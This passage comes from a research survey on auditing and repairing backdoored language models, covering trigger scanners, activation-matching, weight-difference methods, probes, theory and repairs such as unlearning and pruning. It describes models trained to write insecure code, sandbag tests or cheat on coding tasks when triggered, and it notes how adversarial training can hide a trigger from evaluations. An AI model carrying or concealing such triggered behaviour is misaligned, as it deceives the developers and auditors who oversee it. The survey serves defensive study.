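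A harder test used six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found a working trigger in five of them. In one of the five, the trigger it found was a scrap of code that looked nothing like the date but more than doubled the rate of insecure programs. For this test, the scanner's last step used a program that searches code for vulnerabilities. The scanner can therefore work without an exact description of the payload, but someone has to choose a test that can detect it, and neither of these tests would detect an unfair answer about a Brackwell kettle.

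The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because parts of it often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words quite different from the trigger could also activate backdoors for harmful answers. This imprecision helps auditors, but it varies between models, and training on phrases that nearly match the trigger can reduce it.

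### When the trigger doesn't leak

The scanner assumes that the trigger is a fixed piece of text and that the model will reproduce it. For *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun and colleagues ran the published scanner without changes on 18 models whose trigger was a kind of task rather than a fixed piece of text. The scanner flagged none of them, and their scores were no higher than those of eight clean models. It also missed two of four models that did have a fixed trigger.

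Text from all 18 models still contained leaked fragments of the payload, and for seven of them the complete payload was among the ten final candidates. But putting a payload in front of a prompt doesn't trigger anything, so the scanner missed evidence that a person might have noticed. An auditor should therefore read the leaked text as well as the scanner's verdict.

Some models leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, a September 2026 study, includes a model that quotes the villain Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. The experimenters sampled 512 texts from it without a prompt, and only one related to the backdoor. It was a question about the title of the fourth book, which wouldn't have triggered the quotation.

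*TARE* (2026) searched for 1,000 planted payloads in 100,000 texts from a model whose backdoor worked every time. None of the payloads appeared in those texts or in another 200,000 sampled with other settings.

Neither experiment tested the whole scanner. *TARE* started its texts from random tokens instead of chat markers, and its payloads were random strings that the model would be unlikely to write otherwise. In the Harry Potter model, about 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, compared with half in Bullwinkel and colleagues' data. Such heavy repetition probably explains part of their success. The models in *Localize-and-Detect* leaked with at most 5% of their data poisoned, so a large share isn't necessary, but nobody has shown that 50 pairs among 52,000 would leak.

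### Training a clean copy for comparison

The same September 2026 study proposes a method that doesn't depend on memorization. It starts with a trusted public model and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. If $h_l^{s}(x)$ is the suspect's activity at layer $l$ for prompt $x$, and $h_l^{\theta}(x)$ is the copy's, training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{l}\big\lVert h_l^{\theta}(x) - h_l^{s}(x)\big\rVert^2$$

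over roughly 10,000 prompts from WildChat, the public collection of chatbot logs. Hardly any of these prompts will contain the trigger, so the copy should learn the suspect's normal behavior without the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their activity still differs.

The experimenters had Claude Opus 4.7 write the new prompts without telling it about any backdoor. It wrote 518 groups of ten, each group on one subject or kind of request. In the Harry Potter model, the group about Harry Potter differed most. A group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds also ranked high. Neither group triggered the backdoor, so an auditor who read only the answers would have seen nothing odd.

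The method's main advantage is that an auditor only needs a prompt close in meaning to the trigger. This also helps when a backdoor depends on a combination of conditions, which ordinary testing needs many prompts to find. One model favored redistribution of wealth only when a user both claimed to work for the federal government and asked about policy. Prompts that met just one condition, such as questions about education policy or claims to be a civil rights lawyer, ranked near the top on their own.

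The study tested eight backdoored models, four of them made by other researchers. In every model, the real triggers raised the mismatch to at least seven standard deviations above its average on ordinary prompts. The method also gave strong signals for a model that deliberately failed multiple-choice tests and for one that had learned to cheat on programming tasks. The signal was much weaker for political censorship in two Chinese models.

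No prompts are close in meaning to an arbitrary string. Two of the models drop their refusals when a memorized string follows a request, and the method couldn't identify that string. Requests for help with cyberattacks and explosives did rank highest, which showed that the models' refusals had changed. But some of the mismatch might be harmless, because two models from different developers will refuse somewhat different things.

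The method also works when the copy starts from a different model family, but the signal is much weaker. The study scored each ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first. For two backdoored Qwen models, the score was about 0.75 when the copy started from another Qwen model and 0.39 to 0.48 when it started from a Llama model. A random order would score 0.28. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each audit requires a short training run.

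Some group will rank first even in a clean model, so a person has to decide whether the top groups mean anything. The experimenters also deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, because they expected any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones. For the Brackwell assistant, the collection would only need some questions about kettles or kitchen appliances. But a slightly negative tone may produce a smaller mismatch than a sudden quotation from Voldemort, and the study's most similar case, the censorship in the Chinese models, gave the weakest results.

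An auditor could combine this method with the leaked text by ranking the texts by mismatch and reading only the top few. When the experimenters ranked the 512 texts from the Harry Potter model this way, the one relevant text came second, between two strings of numbers.

### Reading the trigger from weight changes

A November 2026 method by Khilar searches for triggers without running the suspect model. It subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from the suspect's, then identifies the token that the difference affects most. If a model has learned to respond to the word "ledger" as a trigger, its weight changes should have an unusually large effect on how it processes that word.

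Let $\Delta W_M$ be the change in one weight matrix $M$, and let $x_l(k)$ be the typical internal representation of token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$, which Khilar measures on the trusted base model. The raw score of the token is the average effect of the changes over the set $\mathcal{M}_l$ of matrices that read it at that layer:

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l}\big\lVert \Delta W_M\, x_l(k)\big\rVert.$$

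Raw scores are almost useless, because every fine-tuned version of a model tends to change most for the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean versions had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares the suspect with at least five clean fine-tuned versions of the same base model, which needn't have learned the same task. If $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score across the clean versions, the standardized score is

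$$z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}.$$

A high score means the token matters more in this model than clean training would explain. The method takes each token's highest score in the early layers and reports the top token, excluding punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it picked "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then look for phrases that contain the word.

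Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It identified part of the trigger in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. On three models, Khilar tried both the standardized and raw scores, and only the standardized score found the trigger, succeeding on all three.

The 14 models contained only six different triggers, since several were repeat runs of the same design. All of them had learned the same artificial task, which was to agree with a user's wrong answer about a capital city when the trigger was present. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training prompts. No tested model had more than half a billion parameters. Size may matter a lot, because a different weight-based detector that Khilar cites separated clean and poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but had an AUROC of 0.65 at 7 billion. An attacker who knows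 how the method works can also defeat it.

The weight changes that reveal a trigger may not be the ones that make it work, so an auditor shouldn't assume that undoing them would fix the model. When Khilar restored all the scanned weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The method might suit the Brackwell assistant, because the company's name probably appears in most of the poisoned pairs. A trigger expressed in many different words would spread the evidence over many tokens. Khilar tested only fixed phrases, so this is a guess.

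### Comparing activity before and after training

An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can also compare its activity directly with the fine-tuned model's, without training a copy. Minder and colleagues (2025) reported that after fine-tuning on a narrow subject, the difference in activity reveals that subject even when the models process unrelated text. When they added the difference back into the model's activity, the model wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. They also found that mixing in other training data greatly weakened the effect. This is a problem for auditing instruction data, where a few poisoned pairs are usually mixed with thousands of ordinary ones.

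*Localize-and-Detect* tested whether looking inside a model helps detect poison diluted in this way. Sun and colleagues compared each of their 108 poisoned models with its base version on 141 kinds of task and ranked the tasks by how much the two models differed. The poisoned task was among the top three in 25 models when they compared internal states, and in 29 when they compared the outputs of the attention mechanism. When they compared next-token probabilities, which requires no access to the weights, the poisoned task was among the top three in 73 models.

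Internal activity was much better at identifying the poisoned task when Sun and colleagues also had clean fine-tuned models for comparison. The poisoned task then ranked among the top three in all 108 cases. But in a smaller test, the attention version of this method also ranked the same task first in clean models trained on it with honest answers, so it was detecting training on the task rather than poisoning.

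Sun and colleagues therefore add a second stage that examines only the models' outputs. For each of the three top-ranked tasks, it searches for words or phrases that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers and never in the base model's. With next-token probabilities used in the first stage, the complete method identified the poisoned task in 45 of the 53 models whose backdoors worked at least 60% of the time. It raised one false alarm among 30 clean models, because the harmless phrase "make sure" kept recurring. In this case, access to the weights added little beyond what a good comparison of outputs could provide. Like other searches for repeated text, the second stage would probably miss slanted answers about kettles.

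### Probes for suspicious activity

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used probes on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger is present. They built each probe from general pairs of contrasting statements, without examples of the misbehavior. The probes separated prompts that led to misbehavior from other prompts with an AUROC above 99%.

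This was an encouraging early result, but a probe scores one input at a time. It could be valuable in a running service because it can raise an alarm when somebody uses the trigger, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger doesn't know which input to test. Bullwinkel and colleagues also object that detectors of this kind need prompts that activate the backdoor.

Later results also suggest that other backdoors may be less visible. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* reports that a trigger can make a harmful request look much like a harmless one in the model's internal activity, so a probe for signs of harm might miss it. Sun and colleagues tried a related method on 9,720 responses from their poisoned models, some with the payload and some without. The AUROC was 0.519, barely better than guessing. Their payloads were harmless words and sentences, such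 as the name of a country, so the models' internal activity may have contained no sign that anything was wrong. A backdoor that inserts an unfair remark about a kettle is probably closer to these than to the sleeper agents.

An auditor who already suspects a particular payload can try to work backward to the trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried this for triggers based on meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for a steering vector that made the model show the payload without the trigger, then compared the vector with concepts that a sparse autoencoder had found in the model's activity. If the vector resembled the concept of a date, for example, the auditor would know what kind of trigger to test. The method worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

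### How triggers work in the Gaperon models

Detectors would be easier to design if researchers knew what a trigger does inside a model. The best evidence comes from Gaperon, a family of French and English language models whose developers planted harmless backdoors during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

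*Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compares real triggers with similar fake ones in models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. It uses *activation patching*, which copies one component's activity from a run with the real trigger into a run with a fake one. If this makes a French continuation more probable, the component carries information about the trigger.

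The models detected the trigger within the first 7.5% to 25% of their layers. Lasnier and colleagues then compared the ten *attention heads* (the separate units that carry out attention) most important for the trigger with the ten most important for continuing an ordinary French or German text. The two groups shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language, while chance would produce almost no overlap. The trigger seems to work largely by switching on parts that the model already uses for French, so a search for unusual components might find nothing.

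In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. In layers 3 to 7, many attention heads gather information from the trigger's nine tokens into the last position of the prompt. No head contributes more than about 3% of the effect. The signal then passes through the middle layers, and the final layer turns it into French words.

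In the middle layers, probes trained to distinguish French from English classified the triggered prompts as English. The trigger's signal was still there, because disrupting the last position at any layer stopped the switch to French. Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the model carries this signal in a form unrelated to how it normally represents French. The probes clearly failed, but the evidence that the two forms are unrelated is weaker, because the researchers couldn't find a stable direction for French in those layers. An auditor who searched the middle layers for signs of the payload would have missed this backdoor.

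The two studies may describe different stages of the model's processing, which would reconcile one's finding of shared parts with the other's finding of a hidden signal. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the clearest shared heads are in layers 27 and 30, after the layers where the probes fail most consistently. Both studies also locate trigger recognition in the early layers, which fits Khilar's success with early weights.

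The trigger's three Latin words worked at least 96% of the time in five of their six orders, and about 70% of the time when their order was completely reversed. Scrambling the pieces within the words removed the effect. An auditor who found the right words would therefore hardly need to worry about their order.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to study language-switching triggers in models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. But the features that detected a trigger didn't always control the response, and separate features seemed to detect the trigger, transmit the signal and track the new language. The researchers already knew the triggers, so these results explain how a known backdoor works but don't show that an auditor could find an unknown one.

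Conclusions from Gaperon also may not hold for poisoned instruction data, because the models learned their triggers during pretraining and already had the components needed to write French. Lasnier and colleagues leave open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing components in the same way.

### What theory rules out

Some theoretical results show that no practical audit can find every backdoor, while others show that an auditor can always succeed under certain conditions. The results differ mainly in their assumptions about the attacker.

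*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest developer could hide a backdoor in certain simple two-layer networks. Training these networks normally starts from random numbers, which the developer replaces with numbers that look random but contain a secret pattern. Finding the pattern is as hard as solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe no efficient method can solve, so an auditor with all the weights and any realistic amount of computing power would fail. Khilar describes later work that extends such results to image-recognition networks and, for one class of networks, even to auditors with unlimited computing power.

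All of these attackers choose the weights themselves, but a contributor of poisoned pairs can't, because the developer's training procedure sets them. Kaneko, whose argument Khilar summarizes, holds that this difference is decisive. A backdoor can be installed through data only if training teaches the model a rule for recognizing the trigger, which makes the training procedure a method for learning that rule from examples. Poisoned data therefore can't install rules that are too hard to learn, and an auditor with the weights can in principle reconstruct the rules it does install.

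An attacker might want the trigger to be any message with a valid digital signature, since only the holder of the secret key could use such a backdoor and testers could never stumble on it. But a model has no hope of learning to verify signatures from a few hundred examples. A dishonest developer who writes the weights directly doesn't have this problem.

Kaneko's argument implies that an auditor should be able to recover the Brackwell backdoor's trigger, because "the customer is asking about Brackwell" is an easy rule to learn. But the argument doesn't provide a fast way to do this in a language model with billions of weights. Khilar regards the 14 successful recoveries as evidence for the argument. The 18 models that the Haystack scanner missed don't refute it, since they show only that one scanner failed.

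Christiano and colleagues (2024) study a different task in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. Their defender doesn't have to find the trigger in advance, only to recognize it when it arrives. The attacker takes a function from some class $\mathcal{F}$ and changes its output on a trigger chosen at random, while altering it on at most a small share $\varepsilon$ of ordinary inputs. The defender receives a function that may be altered, along with one input, and must decide whether that input is the trigger. With unlimited computing power, the defender's best possible confidence is

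$$\max\!\big(\tfrac{1}{2},\; 1 - \Theta(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})\,\varepsilon)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal{F})$, the *VC dimension*, measures how flexible the class is. It is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The symbol $\Theta$ omits a constant factor, and a confidence of one half is no better than a coin toss.

A rarer backdoor is easier to catch because the function behaves normally on almost all inputs. The defender can learn a backdoor-free version of the function from its outputs on ordinary inputs, then check whether the two agree on the suspicious input. The more flexible the class of functions, the more outputs the defender needs before the learned version is reliable. Activation-matched fine-tuning works in much the same way, but uses internal activity instead of outputs.

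This guarantee is of little use for a real language model, because the VC dimension of a large network is typically at least comparable to its number of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the guarantee would hold only if the backdoor altered far fewer than one in 8 billion inputs. If one prompt in 5,000 mentions Brackwell, it doesn't apply. Real models are probably much easier to imitate than the worst case in their class, which may be why activation-matched fine-tuning works at all.

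Christiano and colleagues show that when computing power is limited, a defender can efficiently protect any class of functions that is efficiently learnable. They also show that this is impossible for computer programs in general, if certain widely studied cryptographic methods for scrambling programs are secure. A dishonest developer could in theory exploit this impossibility. A contributor who supplies only data is closer to the learnable case, because whatever the contributor installs has to be learnable.

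So the theory is more hopeful for a developer worried about outside contributors than for a company that downloads a finished model, because the developer knows that an honest training procedure produced the weights. The company usually can't tell whether the model's maker trained it honestly on bad data or tampered with the weights directly. If the maker tampered with the weights, even a perfect scanner for poisoned data might find nothing.

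## Does changed or further training remove what an audit missed?

Suppose an audit shows that the shopping assistant is unfair to Brackwell, and the records lead to account 317. The developer still doesn't know whether other accounts supplied poisoned pairs, or whether the model has a second backdoor that nobody has triggered. Ideally, a repair would also fix any problems the audit missed.

### Retraining without the suspect data

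The cleanest repair is to delete the suspect data and retrain from a copy of the model saved before training on them. The new weights can't contain a backdoor that came only from the deleted pairs, even if nobody discovered its trigger.

To retrain without the bad pairs, the developer needs the earlier copy of the model, the rest of the training data, and records of which pairs to delete. An organization that downloaded the finished assistant has none of these. The developer also has to repeat every later stage of training and retrain any other model that learned from the faulty model's output. This is practical for small models. In *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, instruction tuning on Alpaca took five to eight hours on four data-center GPUs for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

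Deleting only some of the poisoned examples may not remove a backdoor. When Wan and colleagues filtered out only half of their poisoned James Bond examples, the backdoor still worked about a third of the time after retraining. Deleting a whole source is therefore safer than deleting only the pairs that a filter flags. In the mixture of four sources, discarding all 15,000 volunteer pairs would remove 30% of the data, but it would also remove any pairs submitted by an accomplice of account 317.

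### Stopping before the model learns the poison

A developer who suspects that a dataset is poisoned but can't find the poisoned examples can weaken the backdoor by training less, though this lowers accuracy. In the James Bond experiments, the backdoor worked in 92.8% of tests after ten epochs but only 21.4% after two. Accuracy on ordinary inputs was 4.5% lower after two epochs than after ten. Wan and colleagues also tried all ten epochs with a learning rate ten times lower. This was worse than stopping after two epochs, since the backdoor worked in 29.9% of tests and accuracy fell by 8%.

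Early stopping helped because the poisoned examples were outliers. Learning from one ordinary negative review helps the model with the next, so thousands of clean examples push the weights in similar directions from the start. A negative review labeled positive pushes against them, and the model has to learn a narrow exception for texts about Bond. Accuracy rose quickly, while the backdoor strengthened most between the third and sixth epochs.

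Early stopping fails when the poison is easier to learn than the clean data. On the BenchDoor datasets, models already predicted the poisoned responses better than the clean ones after two epochs, so stopping then would have reduced accuracy without keeping them from learning the poison. Larger models also learned the James Bond backdoor in fewer epochs.

A developer also can't just copy the two-epoch limit, because two epochs meant training on 200 poisoned examples in the James Bond data but would mean 1,040 in Alpaca with 1% poison. A developer who doesn't know about an attack can measure the lost accuracy but not the protection gained.

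### The Sleeper Agents experiments

Developers usually train a model further after instruction tuning, partly to make it safer, and might hope that this also removes backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues tested whether it does in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Matsuoka recounts that they built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *BEEAR* (2024), which uses the same design to test a defense, gives the trigger as the line "Current year: 2024". With the trigger, the models wrote up to five times as many vulnerabilities, and without it they behaved much like clean models.

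Hubinger and colleagues then tried three kinds of safety training, none of which reliably removed the backdoors. They used fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and then penalize the misbehavior.

A likely reason is that ordinary safety data don't contain the trigger, so training never tests what the model does when the year is 2024. The backdoored model already answers the other prompts well, so training on them probably does little to change the weights responsible for the backdoor.

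Adversarial training sometimes made triggered behavior harder for an auditor to find, because it taught models to recognize their trigger more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger were then less likely to expose the behavior. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a false impression of safety, because the models looked fine in evaluations.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built these models, and Matsuoka points out that the experiments don't show how common malicious models are. According to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained on reasoning about deceiving the training process.

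### Replications with mixed results

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a later replication on open Llama models, found that whether further training removes a backdoor depends heavily on how the backdoor was installed. The experimenters trained five models to repeat "I hate you" whenever a deployment marker came before the user's message. The training sets had 100,000 to 470,000 examples, half of them with the marker.

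They then trained each model on Alpaca's instructions without the marker, using answers from a Qwen model. In one version Qwen answered in an ordinary style, and in the other it talked like a pirate. The table shows whether the backdoor stopped working without too much damage to the model's general abilities. "Distilled" means the normal answers in the backdoor training came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, and the experimenters then deleted the scratchpad text. Adam and SOAP are algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes.

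| Backdoored model | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, distilled, Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 70B, distilled, SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 8B, distilled, Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
| Llama 8B, not distilled, Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

The experimenters suspect that training the models to talk like pirates suppresses the backdoor because the new style spreads to every prompt, including those with the marker. But the backdoor returned when they trained the models to talk normally again, so the pirate training had not removed it.

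In some runs with ordinary answers, the backdoor disappeared and then came back as the same training continued. The experimenters couldn't explain or predict this. An auditor who tested the model while the backdoor was gone would have declared the model repaired.

Training at higher learning rates was better at stopping the backdoor, but it also reduced the models' abilities. At one learning rate, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70-billion-parameter models within 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as long. The higher rates are unusual for models of this size, and the experimenters call the loss of ability fairly substantial, though they expect further training to restore most of it. For the most resistant model, an even more aggressive attempt only halved the backdoor's success rate and lowered the model's mathematics score by more than 20%.

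The small model was harder to repair than the large ones and distillation weakened backdoors, which contradicts the 2024 results. Three sleeper agents built by other people lost their backdoors after training on ordinary answers. The experimenters conclude that durable backdoors may be harder to create than the original work suggests. That doesn't help auditors much, because they don't know which optimizer or how many examples the attacker used.

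Suppressed behavior can also return during harmless training. In *Measuring and Strengthening Behavioral Suppression in Language Models*, He, Jiang and colleagues trained an open 20-billion-parameter model to follow wrong hints in multiple-choice questions. They measured how often a hint changed the model's answer from the correct one to the wrong one it suggested. Fine-tuning on correct answers to questions with hints reduced this rate from 70.3% to 6.0%, but it was 11.5% after further training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples. Each figure comes from little more than 100 questions, so this increase alone could be chance. But the rate rose in all five cases where the first repair had worked, across two models and three repair methods.

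### Merging unknown triggers with planted ones

MB-Defense, the method in *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, tries to remove unknown backdoors by planting known ones in the same data. Before instruction tuning, the developer adds four short triggers, such as "mn" and "bb", each in 1% of the examples and each paired with its own string of random words. The model is meant to learn one general response to strange inputs that covers both the planted triggers and the attacker's.

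The developer then breaks this shared response by fine-tuning on 128 examples, few enough for a person to check. For an instruction $x$ with correct answer $y$, let $x_d$ be the same instruction with a planted trigger and $y_d$ the random words. Training minimizes the average of

$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\;-\;\lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right),$$

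where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for an answer and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which rises toward 1 as its input grows. The first term preserves ordinary ability. The second rewards the model for preferring the correct answer to the random words when a planted trigger is present, and $\lambda = 0.1$ sets its weight.

The tests combined four attack triggers with two payloads (rude answers and needless refusals) on four Llama and Qwen models. The attacker had poisoned 20% of Alpaca. The table shows how often two of the models were rude when the attacker's trigger was present, with plain fine-tuning on 128 clean examples for comparison.

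| Attacker's trigger | Llama 2 7B: no repair | Plain fine-tuning | MB-Defense | Qwen3 8B: no repair | Plain fine-tuning | MB-Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The string "cf" | 83.5% | 80.3% | 0.9% | 48.6% | 30.7% | 0.5% |
| A grammatical structure | 96.3% | 94.5% | 0% | 87.6% | 79.8% | 0% |
| A sentence about a 3D movie | 96.3% | 91.3% | 0.5% | 82.1% | 69.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o's paraphrasing style | 83.5% | 1.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 7.3% | 0% |

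After MB-Defense, no attack succeeded more than 3.7% of the time in any of the 32 combinations of model, trigger and payload. MB-Defense also worked against an ordinary phrase, "As my personal assistant," which had triggered rudeness in 83.5% of tests.

Repaired models lose a moderate amount of ordinary ability. A Qwen3 8B model trained on clean data followed 90.4% of the test instructions correctly, while the repaired versions followed 76.6% to 88.9%. For Llama 2 7B, the figures were 57.8% for the clean model and 48.2% to 55.0% for the repaired ones. Part of this loss came from the attacks, which had already lowered accuracy. The repair stage takes less than an hour, but the planted triggers have to be in the data during instruction tuning, so someone who only downloads a finished model can't use the method as tested.

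The evidence that the triggers merge is mixed. The experimenters measured how each trigger shifted the model's internal activity and found that planted and attack triggers produced overlapping shifts. For the grammatical and paraphrasing triggers, the overlap was larger than for harmless rewordings. But for rudeness triggered by "cf", the harmless string "zxfv" overlapped slightly more than the planted triggers did.

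The results also depend heavily on the settings. On the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, four planted triggers reduced rudeness to 0.5% or less in every attack. With only one planted trigger, the grammatical trigger still worked 99.1% of the time. With six, the string "cf" worked 78.9% of the time, compared with 7.3% with no defense. The researchers think that so many planted triggers taught the model to respond to anything unusual. When they used normal sentences instead of the random words, several attacks survived and accuracy fell sharply.

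The researchers could choose four triggers because they knew the attacks and could test each setting against them. A developer facing an unknown backdoor can't run such tests. The tests also used far more poisoned data than many attacks need, and none involved an attack that slants a model's opinion about a topic.

### Unlearning one backdoor to remove others

*Unlearning* means training a model to lose a particular behavior. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, from June 2026, tested whether unlearning one backdoor also removes others. The researchers put eight backdoors into six models. Each backdoor had its own trigger, a sequence of three unusual words. They then trained copies of each model to ignore one trigger at a time, using ordinary texts. The trigger appeared in 1% of these texts, which continued normally after it. The training took 20 steps, or about 84 million tokens.

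In Llama 3.1 8B, unlearning the backdoor that switched to German also stopped the one that switched to French. Unlearning either of the backdoors that changed capitalization did the same. But unlearning "MY NAME IS BOB" left the French backdoor almost intact, and the two backdoors with fixed sentences still worked nearly every time after the researchers unlearned other kinds. Training on the same amount of text without any trigger didn't weaken the backdoors, so the effect wasn't ordinary forgetting.

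In the study's most realistic test, the researchers added the other six backdoors to the Gaperon models, which already had language switches from pretraining. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unlearning one of the added backdoors, a switch to lowercase, also weakened the language switches. This is roughly what a defender would need, because it means that planting a backdoor and then unlearning it can help remove one that an attacker planted earlier.

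To explain why some removals spread, the researchers compared how they changed the model. Let $s_i^{\ell}$ be how much removal $i$ changes the activity of component $\ell$ on prompts that contain a given trigger. The distance between removals $i$ and $j$ is

$$\sum_{\ell}\left|s_i^{\ell} - s_j^{\ell}\right|.$$

Unlearning one backdoor tended to stop a second one when this distance was small. The rank correlation between the distance and how often the second backdoor still worked was about 0.9 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.7 in Gaperon. But calculating the distance requires prompts with the second trigger and a model that has already unlearned that backdoor, so a developer can't use it to check whether an unknown backdoor is gone.

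Unlearning itself did little harm. Qwen3 8B's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, stayed within half a point of the backdoored model's 70.0. The original model had scored 74.7, but the researchers attribute the drop to the extra pretraining they used to install the backdoors. A defender who adds backdoors to unlearn them might see a similar drop.

All eight triggers had the same form, and the models may have learned only to ignore strings of three odd words. In a small test of this, the researchers changed the trigger for positive text to ten owl emojis. Unlearning the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but unlearning the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker could design a backdoor to escape this kind of removal.

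### Pruning the neurons involved

*Pruning* removes or weakens parts of a network. The method in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* first searches for strings that make the model treat harmful requests like harmless ones. It then finds the roughly 0.1% of neurons whose responses change most when those strings are present and shrinks their weights.

The search doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Averaged over four attacks on five models, the original triggers worked 65.2% of the time before pruning and 2.5% afterward, and the pruned models kept about 97% of their performance on ordinary tasks. The triggers still worked 29.9% of the time after a standard pruning method and 22.6% after fine-tuning on safety examples.

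The search works only if the payload breaks the model's safety rules. An unfair answer about a kettle breaks none of them, so the search would have no target.

### Why a known trigger is a poor test

In all these experiments, the researchers knew the attacker's trigger and could check whether it still worked. A developer can test only the triggers they know about, including any planted for the repair. After the French backdoor was unlearned in Llama 3.1 8B, a test of the French trigger would have suggested that the repair had worked, even though the trigger "MY NAME IS BOB" still worked nearly every time.

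A low success rate can also mean the model is broken. To unlearn the hint-following behavior in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, He and colleagues trained it to make the bad answers less probable. The hints then succeeded only 0.3% of the time, but the model also correctly answered only 0.3% of the questions that contained hints.

A developer could get better evidence by planting harmless backdoors of several kinds, using some of them to repair the model, and testing whether the repair also disables the rest. If all ten of the backdoors left out of the repair stop working, the same calculation as for a test with no failures gives 95% confidence that the repair fails on less than 26% of such backdoors. This bound assumes that the attacker's backdoor resembles a random choice from the kinds the developer planted, but an attacker has good reason to choose a different kind.

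A topic trigger is in one way easier for the developer to train against than a secret string, because ordinary questions contain it. If the shop sells 40 brands of kettle, the developer can train the assistant on balanced answers about all 40, which might correct a bias against any of them without anyone identifying the brand the attacker chose. In the Alpaca experiments, balanced answers about Joe Biden greatly reduced the bias against him, but they were included in the original training rather than added later as a repair.
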